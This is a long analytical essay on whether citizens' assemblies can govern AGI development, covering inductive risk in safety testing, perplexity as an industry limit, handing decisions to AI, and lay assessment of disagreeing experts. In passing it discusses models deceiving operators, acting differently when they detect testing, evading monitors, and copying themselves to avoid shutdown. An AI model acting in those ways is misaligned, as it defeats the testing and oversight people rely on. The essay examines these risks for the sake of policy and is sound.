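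The formula adds up everyone's losses without accounting for who bears them. A year's delay lowers an investor's returns, but someone with an incurable disease might die before a cure arrives. A catastrophe would harm billions of people who would gain little from AGI and never agreed to the risk.

The formula also leaves out whether anyone can undo the result. It treats a 1% chance of losing everything the same as a certain loss of a hundredth of everything. Many people would accept the certain loss and refuse the gamble, because a society that has lost a hundredth of what it has can recover. A delay also gives people time to learn more before they choose, but the formula counts this only if d already includes it.

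Finally, B and L depend on facts as well as values, although the proposal to divide the labour treats them as purely matters of value. To estimate them, members have to forecast how many lives a year of faster medical research would save, and whether the catastrophe would kill a hundred thousand people or everyone. When members say that L is 1,000 times B, they have already relied on somebody's account of the facts.

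### How much evidence is enough?

Experts also make value judgments in their part of the work, just as citizens have to deal with facts in theirs. The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument for this in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner said we should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

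Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". It comes up in quite ordinary safety testing. Suppose an assembly decides that a model must not attempt to deceive its operators in more than 2% of a certain kind of task. Engineers run 300 such tasks, which they have good reason to think are typical, and see no deception at all. That doesn't show the true rate is zero, because a model that deceives people rarely could get through 300 tasks by luck. The highest rate the engineers can't rule out depends on how confident they want to be:

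| Confidence required | Highest rate not ruled out | Does the model pass a 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0% | Yes |
| 99% | 1.5% | Yes |
| 99.9% | 2.3% | No |

The same test results can let a model through or stop it, depending on the confidence level required. Computer science can't determine which level to choose. Scientists often use 95% by convention, but a convention that suits a study of sleep habits might be reckless for a model that could disable a power grid. However, a stricter standard also stops more models that are safe.

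In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists needn't accept or reject a hypothesis. They could report how probable it is and let others decide what to do about it. For AI this is good but incomplete advice. An expert who tells an assembly "the model is safe" has made a decision that the members could have made themselves if given the full set of probabilities.

But Rudner had anticipated the reply. To report a probability, a scientist must first accept that it is right, which means deciding that the calculations and data behind it are good enough.

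Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, showed in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) how early these judgments begin. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about which showed tumours. Some slides were borderline, but each had to be classified. A pathologist who tends to classify them as tumours will make dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to needless regulation, while one who tends to classify them as healthy may leave people exposed to a poison. The probability a regulator sees already depends on how the borderline slides were classified.

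AI testers also face borderline cases. When a model gives a false answer, they have to decide whether it was trying to deceive someone or had made a mistake. A model may also behave well because it has detected that it's being tested. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware that they're being tested, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). So the 300 clean results in the example might be much weaker evidence than they seem, and testers would have to judge how much weaker.

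Douglas distinguishes two roles that values can play in science, most fully in her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). Values may properly affect how much evidence a scientist demands before accepting a claim, but they may not take the place of evidence. A tester who fears a disaster can reasonably ask for 3,000 trials instead of 300, but can't report deception that nobody saw.

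Inductive risk weakens the critic's first premise, because even the supposedly technical part of a decision involves choices about which mistakes are worse, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't qualify anyone to make those choices for everyone else. But it also undermines the reply that lay people can decide on values and ignore the technical questions, because they can't say how much evidence they want without roughly understanding what the evidence is and how it might mislead them.

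Courts handle a similar problem by setting the standard of proof in law. A forensic scientist says how well a blood sample matches, but doesn't decide that a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An assembly on AGI could likewise decide whether a company must show that a model is safe or a regulator must show that it's dangerous, and how strong the proof must be. Testers would still make borderline calls, but they could report how many they made and how the result would change if those calls had gone the other way.

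### Should people hand decisions over to AI?

Some disputes are much less technical than this. In late November 2026, AI leaders quarrelled in public over whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems once it is safe. The reasoning resembles a common argument about self-driving cars, that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the car drives more safely than a person. By the same reasoning, once an AI prevents disasters better than any human, refusing to let it do so may be irrational or even wrong.

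Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

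Even if everyone agreed that an AI could run a country's health budget and save 10,000 more lives a year than its ministers do, they could still reasonably disagree about whether to let it. This is Estlund's boss question with a machine as the expert. Some would say that the lives matter more than who controls the budget, while others would say that self-government is worth keeping even if those lives are lost. Amodei has said that there will be many cases in which people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An engineer could help to check the figure of 10,000, but has no better claim than a bus driver to say what self-government is worth.

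Facts still matter here, though less. Much depends on whether people could take the power back, and whether a system that decides well in testing would keep doing so for decades. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people could lose control without ever handing it over, because finance, politics and science would become too complicated for anyone to follow. Amodei's own main exception, his opposition to letting AI build its successors without adequate human supervision, rests largely on a forecast that their abilities could then grow faster than people can control or adapt to.

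An assembly would have trouble being useful on this question for a different reason. If its members voted that people must remain in control, they would repeat what Altman, Wang and Amodei already say. Amodei complains of rivals who "repeat slogans" about human control without making their products any different, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). To be worth following, an assembly's answer would have to cover particular cases, such as whether an AI may refuse someone parole or fire a weapon without a person's approval. Amodei has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first. Members who wanted to forbid these weapons would have to consider how a war against an enemy that had them would go, which they could hardly do without military advice.

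### Is perplexity a good speed limit?

In the same weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had a much more technical disagreement about how to measure progress in AI. It began on 22 November, when Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for a measure that all developers could use. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to pass a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

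Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. If it typically gives the correct token a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2. If it gives one in four, its perplexity is 4, so a lower number is better. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69.

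GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the abilities models gained along the way, from fluent conversation to expert hacking. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. A general measure such as loss is attractive mainly because a limit on it might stop a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. A test of hacking skill would detect only hacking skill. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

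Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

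Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to tokens that occur. Auditors would notice that trick, though perhaps not subtler ones. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions.

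Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a certain word a one in four chance. The first treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 4. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a one in two chance, so its perplexity per token is 2. The second model looks much better, although both predict the word equally well. An unadjusted limit on perplexity per token would therefore restrain Anthropic before OpenAI. Measuring per character would remove this particular distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for testing every company.

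Lay people should not vote on most of this, because the questions are factual, such as whether loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. The specialists also agree more than their dispute suggests. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and he himself listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties. Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, but says it misses at least half the picture.

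The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to adopt a flawed limit now. Larsen and colleagues would welcome even a simple cap on pretraining, provided a reasonable outsider judged compliance, because they think slowing down is urgent and expect companies to improve the rule later. Others might prefer to wait for a better rule because they worry more about driving research into reinforcement learning or holding back useful models for nothing. A cap that stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3 would make two errors, holding back one model needlessly and letting through another that it should have stopped. The two sides make different technical forecasts, but they may also disagree about which error is worse.

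No measure determines where the limit should be, either. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't name a first limit, anyone to check it or a penalty for breaking it. An assembly couldn't sensibly choose between a loss of 0.72 and one of 0.70, but it could decide how often a safeguard may fail and what people must be able to do before companies go further, such as catching a model that hides its intentions. Specialists would have to turn those decisions into a test, then explain to the assembly in plain language which dangerous models it might miss and which harmless ones it would stop. Members could reject the test on those grounds without being able to do the calculations behind it.

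## How much do lay participants learn?

Assembly members have to follow an explanation of what a safety test measures before they can reject it because of the harmless models it would stop. The critic's second premise is that lay people can't follow such technical explanations well enough, even after briefings. Since the 1990s, researchers have given members of mini-publics factual quizzes, mostly on subjects other than AI, and the results bear directly on that premise.

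### How researchers measure learning

Researchers ask participants the same factual questions at recruitment and again at the end. If the average score rises from 50% to 70%, the event may not have caused the whole 20-point gain, because the subject may have been in the news or participants may have looked up answers after first seeing the questions.

The people who attend may also have known more to begin with. openDemocracy's *On knowledge and democracy* raises this doubt about a Europe-wide Deliberative Poll in 2007. Researchers first surveyed 3,500 people, of whom 362 attended. The researchers reported a knowledge gain of 16%, but the attendees were already 10.9% ahead of the original sample when they arrived. The attendees might have read up beforehand, or they might have been better informed already, since 57.7% had at least some university education.

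A control group helps to separate these explanations. It consists of similar people who answer the same questions at about the same times but don't attend. If their score rises from 50% to 58%, only 12 points of the attendees' 20-point gain can be attributed to the event. Ideally a lottery decides which volunteers attend and which become controls. Even answering a survey twice can change people's answers. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) found this in two large online polls, one about generative AI. The controls' opinions moved closer together between the first survey and the second, though they had no briefing or discussion.

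Some researchers also return months later to see what people remember. Many ask participants whether they feel they have learned something, which is useful to know but is not a test of what they learned. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain how the devices worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. A fluent or one-sided briefing on neural networks could easily produce the same false confidence.

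### Crime, the euro and breast screening

*Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell) describes the first Deliberative Poll, which brought 301 people to Manchester for a weekend in April 1994 to discuss crime. The average score on four true-or-false questions about the legal system rose from 53% to 71%. The share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who knew that it had more prisoners serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Participants showed no measurable gain on general questions about British politics, which the weekend wasn't about.

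This is a real gain, but the test had only four questions, so an 18-point rise means the average person went from about two correct answers to about three. There was also no control group. Luskin and colleagues think outside events are unlikely to explain the changes, since nothing obvious in the news would account for them. They are probably right, because it's hard to see why people would have learned so much about life sentences from outside events in a few weeks and nothing about Parliament.

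A Danish poll in 2000 had a better design. Denmark was about to hold a referendum on joining the euro, and 364 people spent a weekend discussing it with one another, with experts and with politicians. Andersen and Hansen (2002), in *Deliberativt demokrati og den nationale folkehøring om euroen*, report the participants' answers to seven factual questions at four points in time, along with those of two samples of the public. Averaging the seven gives these scores:

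| When | Participants | Public |
|---|---|---|
| At recruitment | 61% | 56% |
| On arrival | 75% | Not tested |
| End of the weekend | 83% | 62% (tested around this time) |
| Three months later | 82% | Not tested |

The participants gained 22 points, while the public, in the middle of a referendum campaign, gained 6. The 16-point difference is roughly one extra right answer out of seven. Well over half of the participants' gain came before they arrived, when they had received written arguments for and against the euro and knew they would soon have to discuss it with strangers. The discussions themselves account for at most the last 8 points or so.

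Results on the separate questions suggest that the process added most to participants' knowledge of facts that the public was not learning from the campaign. The share of participants who knew that the euro coins would have a national side rose from 53% to 94%, but the public's share also rose, from 49% to 76%, probably because people were learning this from the news. The share of the public who knew that a euro member could be fined for running too large a budget deficit barely changed, from 34% to 36%, while among participants it rose from 41% to 80%.

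Breast-cancer screening is a more technical subject than crime or the euro, and closer to what an assembly on AGI would face, because it involves small probabilities, disputed evidence and a trade-off between benefits and harms that fall on different people. Screening saves some lives, but it also finds cancers that would never have caused trouble (overdiagnosis), and doctors treat those too because they can't tell which they are. In September 2020, 89 Danes watched a 20-minute video about screening and discussed the subject online for about five hours. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* (Jensen, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share with a high level of knowledge rose from 1% at recruitment to 56% after the video. The test had 13 questions on concepts and numbers, according to a later paper on the same event, *Mammography screening*.

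That is a large improvement for a short lesson, but 44% of the group still fell short, and they would have gone on to advise on a national health programme. The researchers cite studies showing that doctors also struggle with medical statistics, so it would be unfair to expect a perfect score. But if an assembly had binding power, its organisers would need to know who had fallen behind and go over the material again with them before the vote.

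### Do the gains last?

In Denmark, what participants learned lasted at least three months, by which time their average score had slipped by only a point. The researchers didn't test the public again then, so nobody knows how much of the participants' lead remained after the last weeks of the campaign had informed everyone else.

A Hungarian study is less encouraging. *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event* (Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer, 2015) followed up a weekend poll on unemployment and the European Union held in and around Kaposvár in June 2008. A year later, it compared 90 participants with 96 people who had been interested in attending but hadn't. Right after the event, participants knew more about rules, such as who qualifies for welfare benefits, but not significantly more about figures, such as the unemployment rate. After a year they still knew more than when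 they started, but the control group had caught up, mainly by learning the figures.

The financial crisis may explain this because it put unemployment in the news, but Lengyel and colleagues point out that participants should then have learned the figures too. Each group also had fewer than 100 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference. A year later, participants also rated the event significantly lower for improving their factual knowledge than they had at the time, and put more weight on the payment as a reason for having come. In Denmark, by contrast, participants had both scored higher and said they felt much better informed.

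Forgetting doesn't matter much if members vote on the last day. It would matter for an assembly that met over most of a year with long gaps between weekends, or one that officials called back to review their handling of an emergency. AI also changes fast enough that even what members remember correctly could be out of date.

### Who learns most?

A few well-educated members might learn a lot while the others learn little and simply agree with them. This is hard to check with a quiz, because people who already know a subject often learn the most, but someone who gets every question right at the start can't improve her score. Luskin and colleagues therefore used the final score instead of the gain to indicate who had learned most. By that measure, the people who had learned most also changed their opinions most in four of the five policy areas. But a high final score may partly reflect what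 people already knew.

Researchers have much more data on people who read an assembly-like body's conclusions without taking part. Oregon set up the Citizens' Initiative Review in 2009 to help voters evaluate ballot measures. A panel of 20 to 24 residents hears from supporters, opponents and neutral experts for four or five days and writes a one-page statement, which the state has printed in its official pamphlet for voters. Other states have tried the same design. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled 13 experiments from five states, with 10,872 voters. Some voters read a panel's statement, while others read the official guide or nothing. All then judged whether certain claims were true and said how sure they were. A confident wrong answer scored −2, "don't know" scored 0 and a confident right answer scored +2.

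Readers did better than non-readers, and people with little formal education gained as much as graduates. Age, sex and interest in politics made no detectable difference to how much readers gained, but ethnicity made a small one. Among white voters, the share who were confidently right was about ten percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers, compared with seven points among Hispanic voters. Asian and black voters also gained somewhat less than white voters. Ársælsson and Gastil couldn't explain the gap by what people already knew or by their faith in deliberation. They suspect that minority voters doubted whether such a small and mostly white panel had heard their concerns, but they didn't test this directly.

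The quiz claims came from the statements, so the experiments partly measured whether people remembered and believed a page they had just read. They did not measure how much the panel members learned. The results do suggest that a good page of plain prose can inform people with very different amounts of schooling, which is encouraging for the briefings an assembly would use. This also matters for legitimacy, because most people bound by a decision on AGI would only ever read about it.

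### How much expertise does a decision on AGI need?

A rise from 61% to 83% doesn't show whether 83% is enough. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a more useful scale in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as training frontier models. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work intelligently with the people who do it, without being able to do it.

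Collins has shown that a person can learn to discuss a technical field like a specialist without working in it. Since the 1970s, he had been talking to physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, but he had never built a detector himself. In a test published in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine other specialists tried to tell from the answers which of them was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

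Without those conversations, reading can mislead. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, warned that the AIDS drug AZT was dangerously toxic and pointed to scientific literature on the internet. Such papers existed, but Collins uses the case to show that someone reading alone had no way of knowing that specialists had already considered those worries and judged that the drug's benefits outweighed them. An assembly member who searched for papers on AI risk by herself could make the same mistake, and either overestimate or underestimate the danger.

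Lay people can become interactional experts if they work at it. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how American AIDS activists in the 1980s and 1990s taught themselves immunology and drug trial design, argued with researchers as near-equals and changed how trials were run. But this took them years, and many of them were trying to save their own lives.

An assembly has much less time. At six hours a day, a four-day assembly gets 24 hours and a fourteen-day one gets 84, about two working weeks. openDemocracy's *Deliberative polling pros and cons* argues that a weekend is too short and that people analyse an issue more deeply over a week or longer. That seems plausible, but two weeks won't give anyone interactional expertise in machine learning. A diligent member would probably finish knowing about as much as someone who has read a few good popular books and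 questioned several specialists.

Whether this is enough depends on the decision, but none of the decisions that suit an assembly requires contributory expertise. To set a risk limit or say who should benefit from AGI, members need to understand what could go wrong, what a probability means and what a test can miss. The breast-screening poll suggests that many people could learn this in a few days, and that some wouldn't.

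It is harder to estimate how much a year's delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Interactional expertise would help greatly here, because someone fluent in the field can notice when a specialist dodges a question or presents a fringe view as common knowledge. The assembly could hire staff with that fluency who are independent of the companies. Members would then rely on the staff's judgment as well as the witnesses', and would need a way to decide whom to trust.

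### Would a good score show good judgment?

All of these quizzes used questions with known answers, such as whether Denmark could be fined for its deficit. Organisers could write a similar quiz for an assembly on AGI, with questions such as whether a lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better or worse, whether engineers write a model's behaviour line by line, and whether the White House accord is legally binding.

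The decision depends on a different kind of question, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well after release, or what China would do if American companies slowed down. Nobody can mark a member's answers to these. Knowing the settled facts is not enough to settle the policy, because specialists who know them disagree about it. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic would presumably both get full marks on any quiz about language models, but they disagree about how much weight a limit should put on perplexity.

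True facts can also push people in one direction. Participants in the British crime poll learned best that Britain had an unusually large prison population and unusually many life sentences. Over the same weekend, support for sending more offenders to prison fell, and Luskin and colleagues suggest that these facts were part of the reason. That response may have been sensible, but a briefing that focused on crimes by recently released prisoners could have been just as accurate and might have moved opinion the other way. Members of an AGI assembly could likewise score 100% on a test of their briefing even if it left out the best argument for developing AGI faster.

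A quiz can show that a member isn't ready to vote, but it can't show that she is. Someone who thinks that engineers write a model's rules by hand, for example, will wonder why they don't just delete the bad ones, and will misunderstand most of what the witnesses say about safety.

Researchers have looked for other signs of good judgment. Jensen and colleagues checked whether opinions became steadier and more consistent with one another. On most measures they did, though steady and consistent opinions can still be wrong. The Danish euro participants remembered the facts they had learned, but many of their opinions changed. In the three months after the weekend, half of them shifted their answer on whether the euro would help Danish business, and 58% did so on whether it would harm the welfare state. They may never have really made up their minds, they may still have been thinking, or the referendum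 result may have influenced them.

Collins's experiment suggests a more demanding test. Each member could write the best case for the side she means to vote against, and specialists on that side could try to tell it from one written by a fellow specialist. A member who fooled them would clearly understand the argument she was rejecting, though she might still be wrong to reject it. Organisers could also ask members to forecast things that will be known within months, such as whether the next model will pass a particular safety test, and score the forecasts. This would test members' judgment against events, but someone who is good at predicting test results may be no better than anyone else at judging the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

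## Can lay participants judge experts who disagree?

Members of an assembly on AGI might hear one specialist give a high chance of catastrophe and another call the idea absurd. They couldn't check either claim themselves, so they would have to choose whom to believe. Plato raised this difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders how a man who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls it the novice/expert problem in *Experts*.

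Goldman thinks the philosopher John Hardwig was too pessimistic in arguing that a lay person's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman compares the lay person to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman suggests five similar checks on experts: how they argue, how many other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

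In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues that anyone with a high school education and web access can make checks like these. Her test case, climate change, is much easier than AGI, since a quick search shows an overwhelming majority of specialists on one side.

### Judging an argument from outside

Lay people often can't tell whether an expert's evidence is true or how strongly it supports the conclusion, but they can notice whether the expert answers objections. Anderson imagines someone who rejects evolution and says there are no fossils of creatures in between one species and another. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils linking a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The first person just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

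An assembly could use Anderson's test. Suppose a witness says that engineers could always switch off a dangerous system, and another replies that the system might copy itself to other computers first. If the first witness only repeats his claim, members have a reason to trust him less. But serious specialists rarely argue this badly. When Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disagreed with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI about perplexity, he gave specific objections, some of which Pachocki had anticipated. Both would pass the test, so members would still have to choose between them.

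The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that the test helps much even in spotting industry spokesmen. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. Goldman had already conceded that quick, smooth replies are an unreliable sign of knowledge. AI companies and campaign groups can both send professional spokespeople, while the engineer who knows most about a safeguard may be hesitant. Organisers could reduce the advantage of skilled speakers by also asking witnesses for written answers.

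### When does another expert's agreement count?

Goldman shows that the case for believing nine specialists over one who disagrees depends on how the specialists reached their views. In his example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more about the truth by hearing a follower repeat him.

Suppose an assembly member thinks a claim about AI has a 50% chance of being true. An expert then endorses it, and the member believes this expert endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 40% of false ones. The endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. A second, equally reliable expert who has studied the question separately and endorses the claim doubles the odds again, to 4:1 or 80%. If the second expert just repeats the first, the probability stays at 67%, however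 many others do the same.

In general, if X already believes a hypothesis H, Y's agreement adds support only when:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Y doesn't have to work in isolation to meet this condition. She might listen to X's reasons, try hard to find a flaw and fail.

David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. This seems partly right, since when people choose carefully whom to follow, their choice is at least some evidence that their leader is worth following. Levy's more practical worry is that all scientists rely heavily on colleagues' work, and an outsider who doesn't know the field can't easily tell healthy reliance from groupthink.

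Expert witnesses on AGI may not have formed their views independently. Many of the people who expect a catastrophe have read the same books and online forums, while many who don't expect one work for the same few companies. Assembly members could ask each witness how they came to their view and what evidence would change it. The answers wouldn't settle how independent the witnesses are, but they might show that several got the same argument from one source.

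### What do AI specialists believe?

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. An organiser could truthfully tell an assembly that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, or that researchers put it at 16% on average, so members should see the full distribution of answers.

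More recently, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sought to combine the opinions of 272 specialists from universities, governments, AI safety institutes and large companies. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their estimates. The panel judged 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, new weapons and AI that pursues goals nobody intended.

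Under "business as usual", where organisations and governments take no extra measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. They expected the chances to be lower if organisations and governments instead made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Even then, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

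These numbers are alarming, but members could easily misread them. The researchers' examples of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so a 10% chance of catastrophe in this sense is very different from a 10% chance of extinction. Members also can't add the 24 figures together, because one event, such as a cyberattack using an AI system's dangerous capabilities, could count under several headings.

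In the Delphi method, experts who revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers may correct their mistakes, but they may also just drift towards the average. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement that comes from drift is much weaker evidence than agreement that comes from correcting mistakes. The panel was also broad, and a bank's risk manager who knows a lot about fraud may know no more than an assembly member about whether a future model will resist being switched off.

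Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. That is good advice about what to believe, but an assembly has to recommend something, and companies will keep building while it waits for agreement. Its members can leave open whether the risk is 1% or 16% and look for a policy that would be tolerable either way. This won't always work, because in the earlier calculation about delay, the right choice depended on which expert estimate was used.

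Experts do agree on a few broader points. In 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An assembly could reasonably conclude that the danger deserves serious attention. The signatories didn't agree on how large the danger is or what to do about it.

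### Credentials, interests and track records

Anderson ranks people by their expertise in a field. From lowest to highest, the ranks are lay people, science graduates, scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the field, those who publish research in it, and its leaders, recognisable by their major prizes and elected positions. On climate change, people near the top overwhelmingly agree.

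The most eminent AI researchers disagree about AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, while LeCun has long dismissed such fears. It's also unclear which kind of expertise should count most, because nobody has ever studied a superintelligence. Their prize is good evidence that they understand neural networks, but weaker evidence that they can predict how governments would behave in a race to build AI.

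Anderson also tells people to distrust scientists who avoid peer review, refuse to share data, or go to the press before persuading their colleagues. Applied strictly, this rule would disqualify much of the frontier AI field. Companies keep their training methods secret and announce important results on their own websites, and many of their critics publish in books and blog posts. Assembly members would have to relax the rule to hear from anyone with recent knowledge, though they could still trust a company less if it refuses to let outsiders test a claim.

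Financial interests are easier to discover than good reasoning. Goldman cites a 1999 review of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap may have an innocent explanation, such as companies choosing to study their most promising drugs, but the gap is still large enough that a reader should want to know who funded a study.

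An assembly can't just exclude AI company staff, because they know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. Many of them also own shares or options that would lose value if development stopped. Critics of the companies have interests too, though usually smaller ones. They may depend on donors who worry about AI, or have a book to sell. Members might give extra weight to someone who speaks against their own interest, such as a company scientist who calls the company's product dangerous. But such warnings can also advertise the product's power, or encourage rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow.

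Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence. Most people can't calculate the date of a future solar eclipse, but on the predicted day anyone can look up and see whether an astronomer was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right must know something that others don't.

Track records can help members judge AI experts on short-range forecasts. Members could find out which witnesses correctly predicted how quickly models would improve at mathematics, and which said the improvement would take decades. Track records barely help with forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and a member finds them equally credible. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, the member should raise her trust in the first expert only from 50% to about 52%, because the first gave that outcome 99% and the second gave it 90%. A catastrophe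 would be strong evidence in favor of the second expert, but it would come too late to help prevent the catastrophe.

Levy accepts that people use checks like Goldman's and that the checks often work. He thinks they work mainly by extending people's existing trust to new experts and claims. For example, a professor's credentials will impress someone who trusts universities but make someone who thinks universities are corrupt more suspicious. Many assembly members would start with no idea whom to trust on AGI, and so with no existing trust to extend. The organisers' choice of speakers could therefore matter a great deal.

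### How one speaker moved an audience

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Co-author Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event, and 89 completed both surveys.

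Participants chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Of the 89 participants, 54 kept their original answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, but this makes the shift sound larger than it was.

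People who knew least beforehand moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

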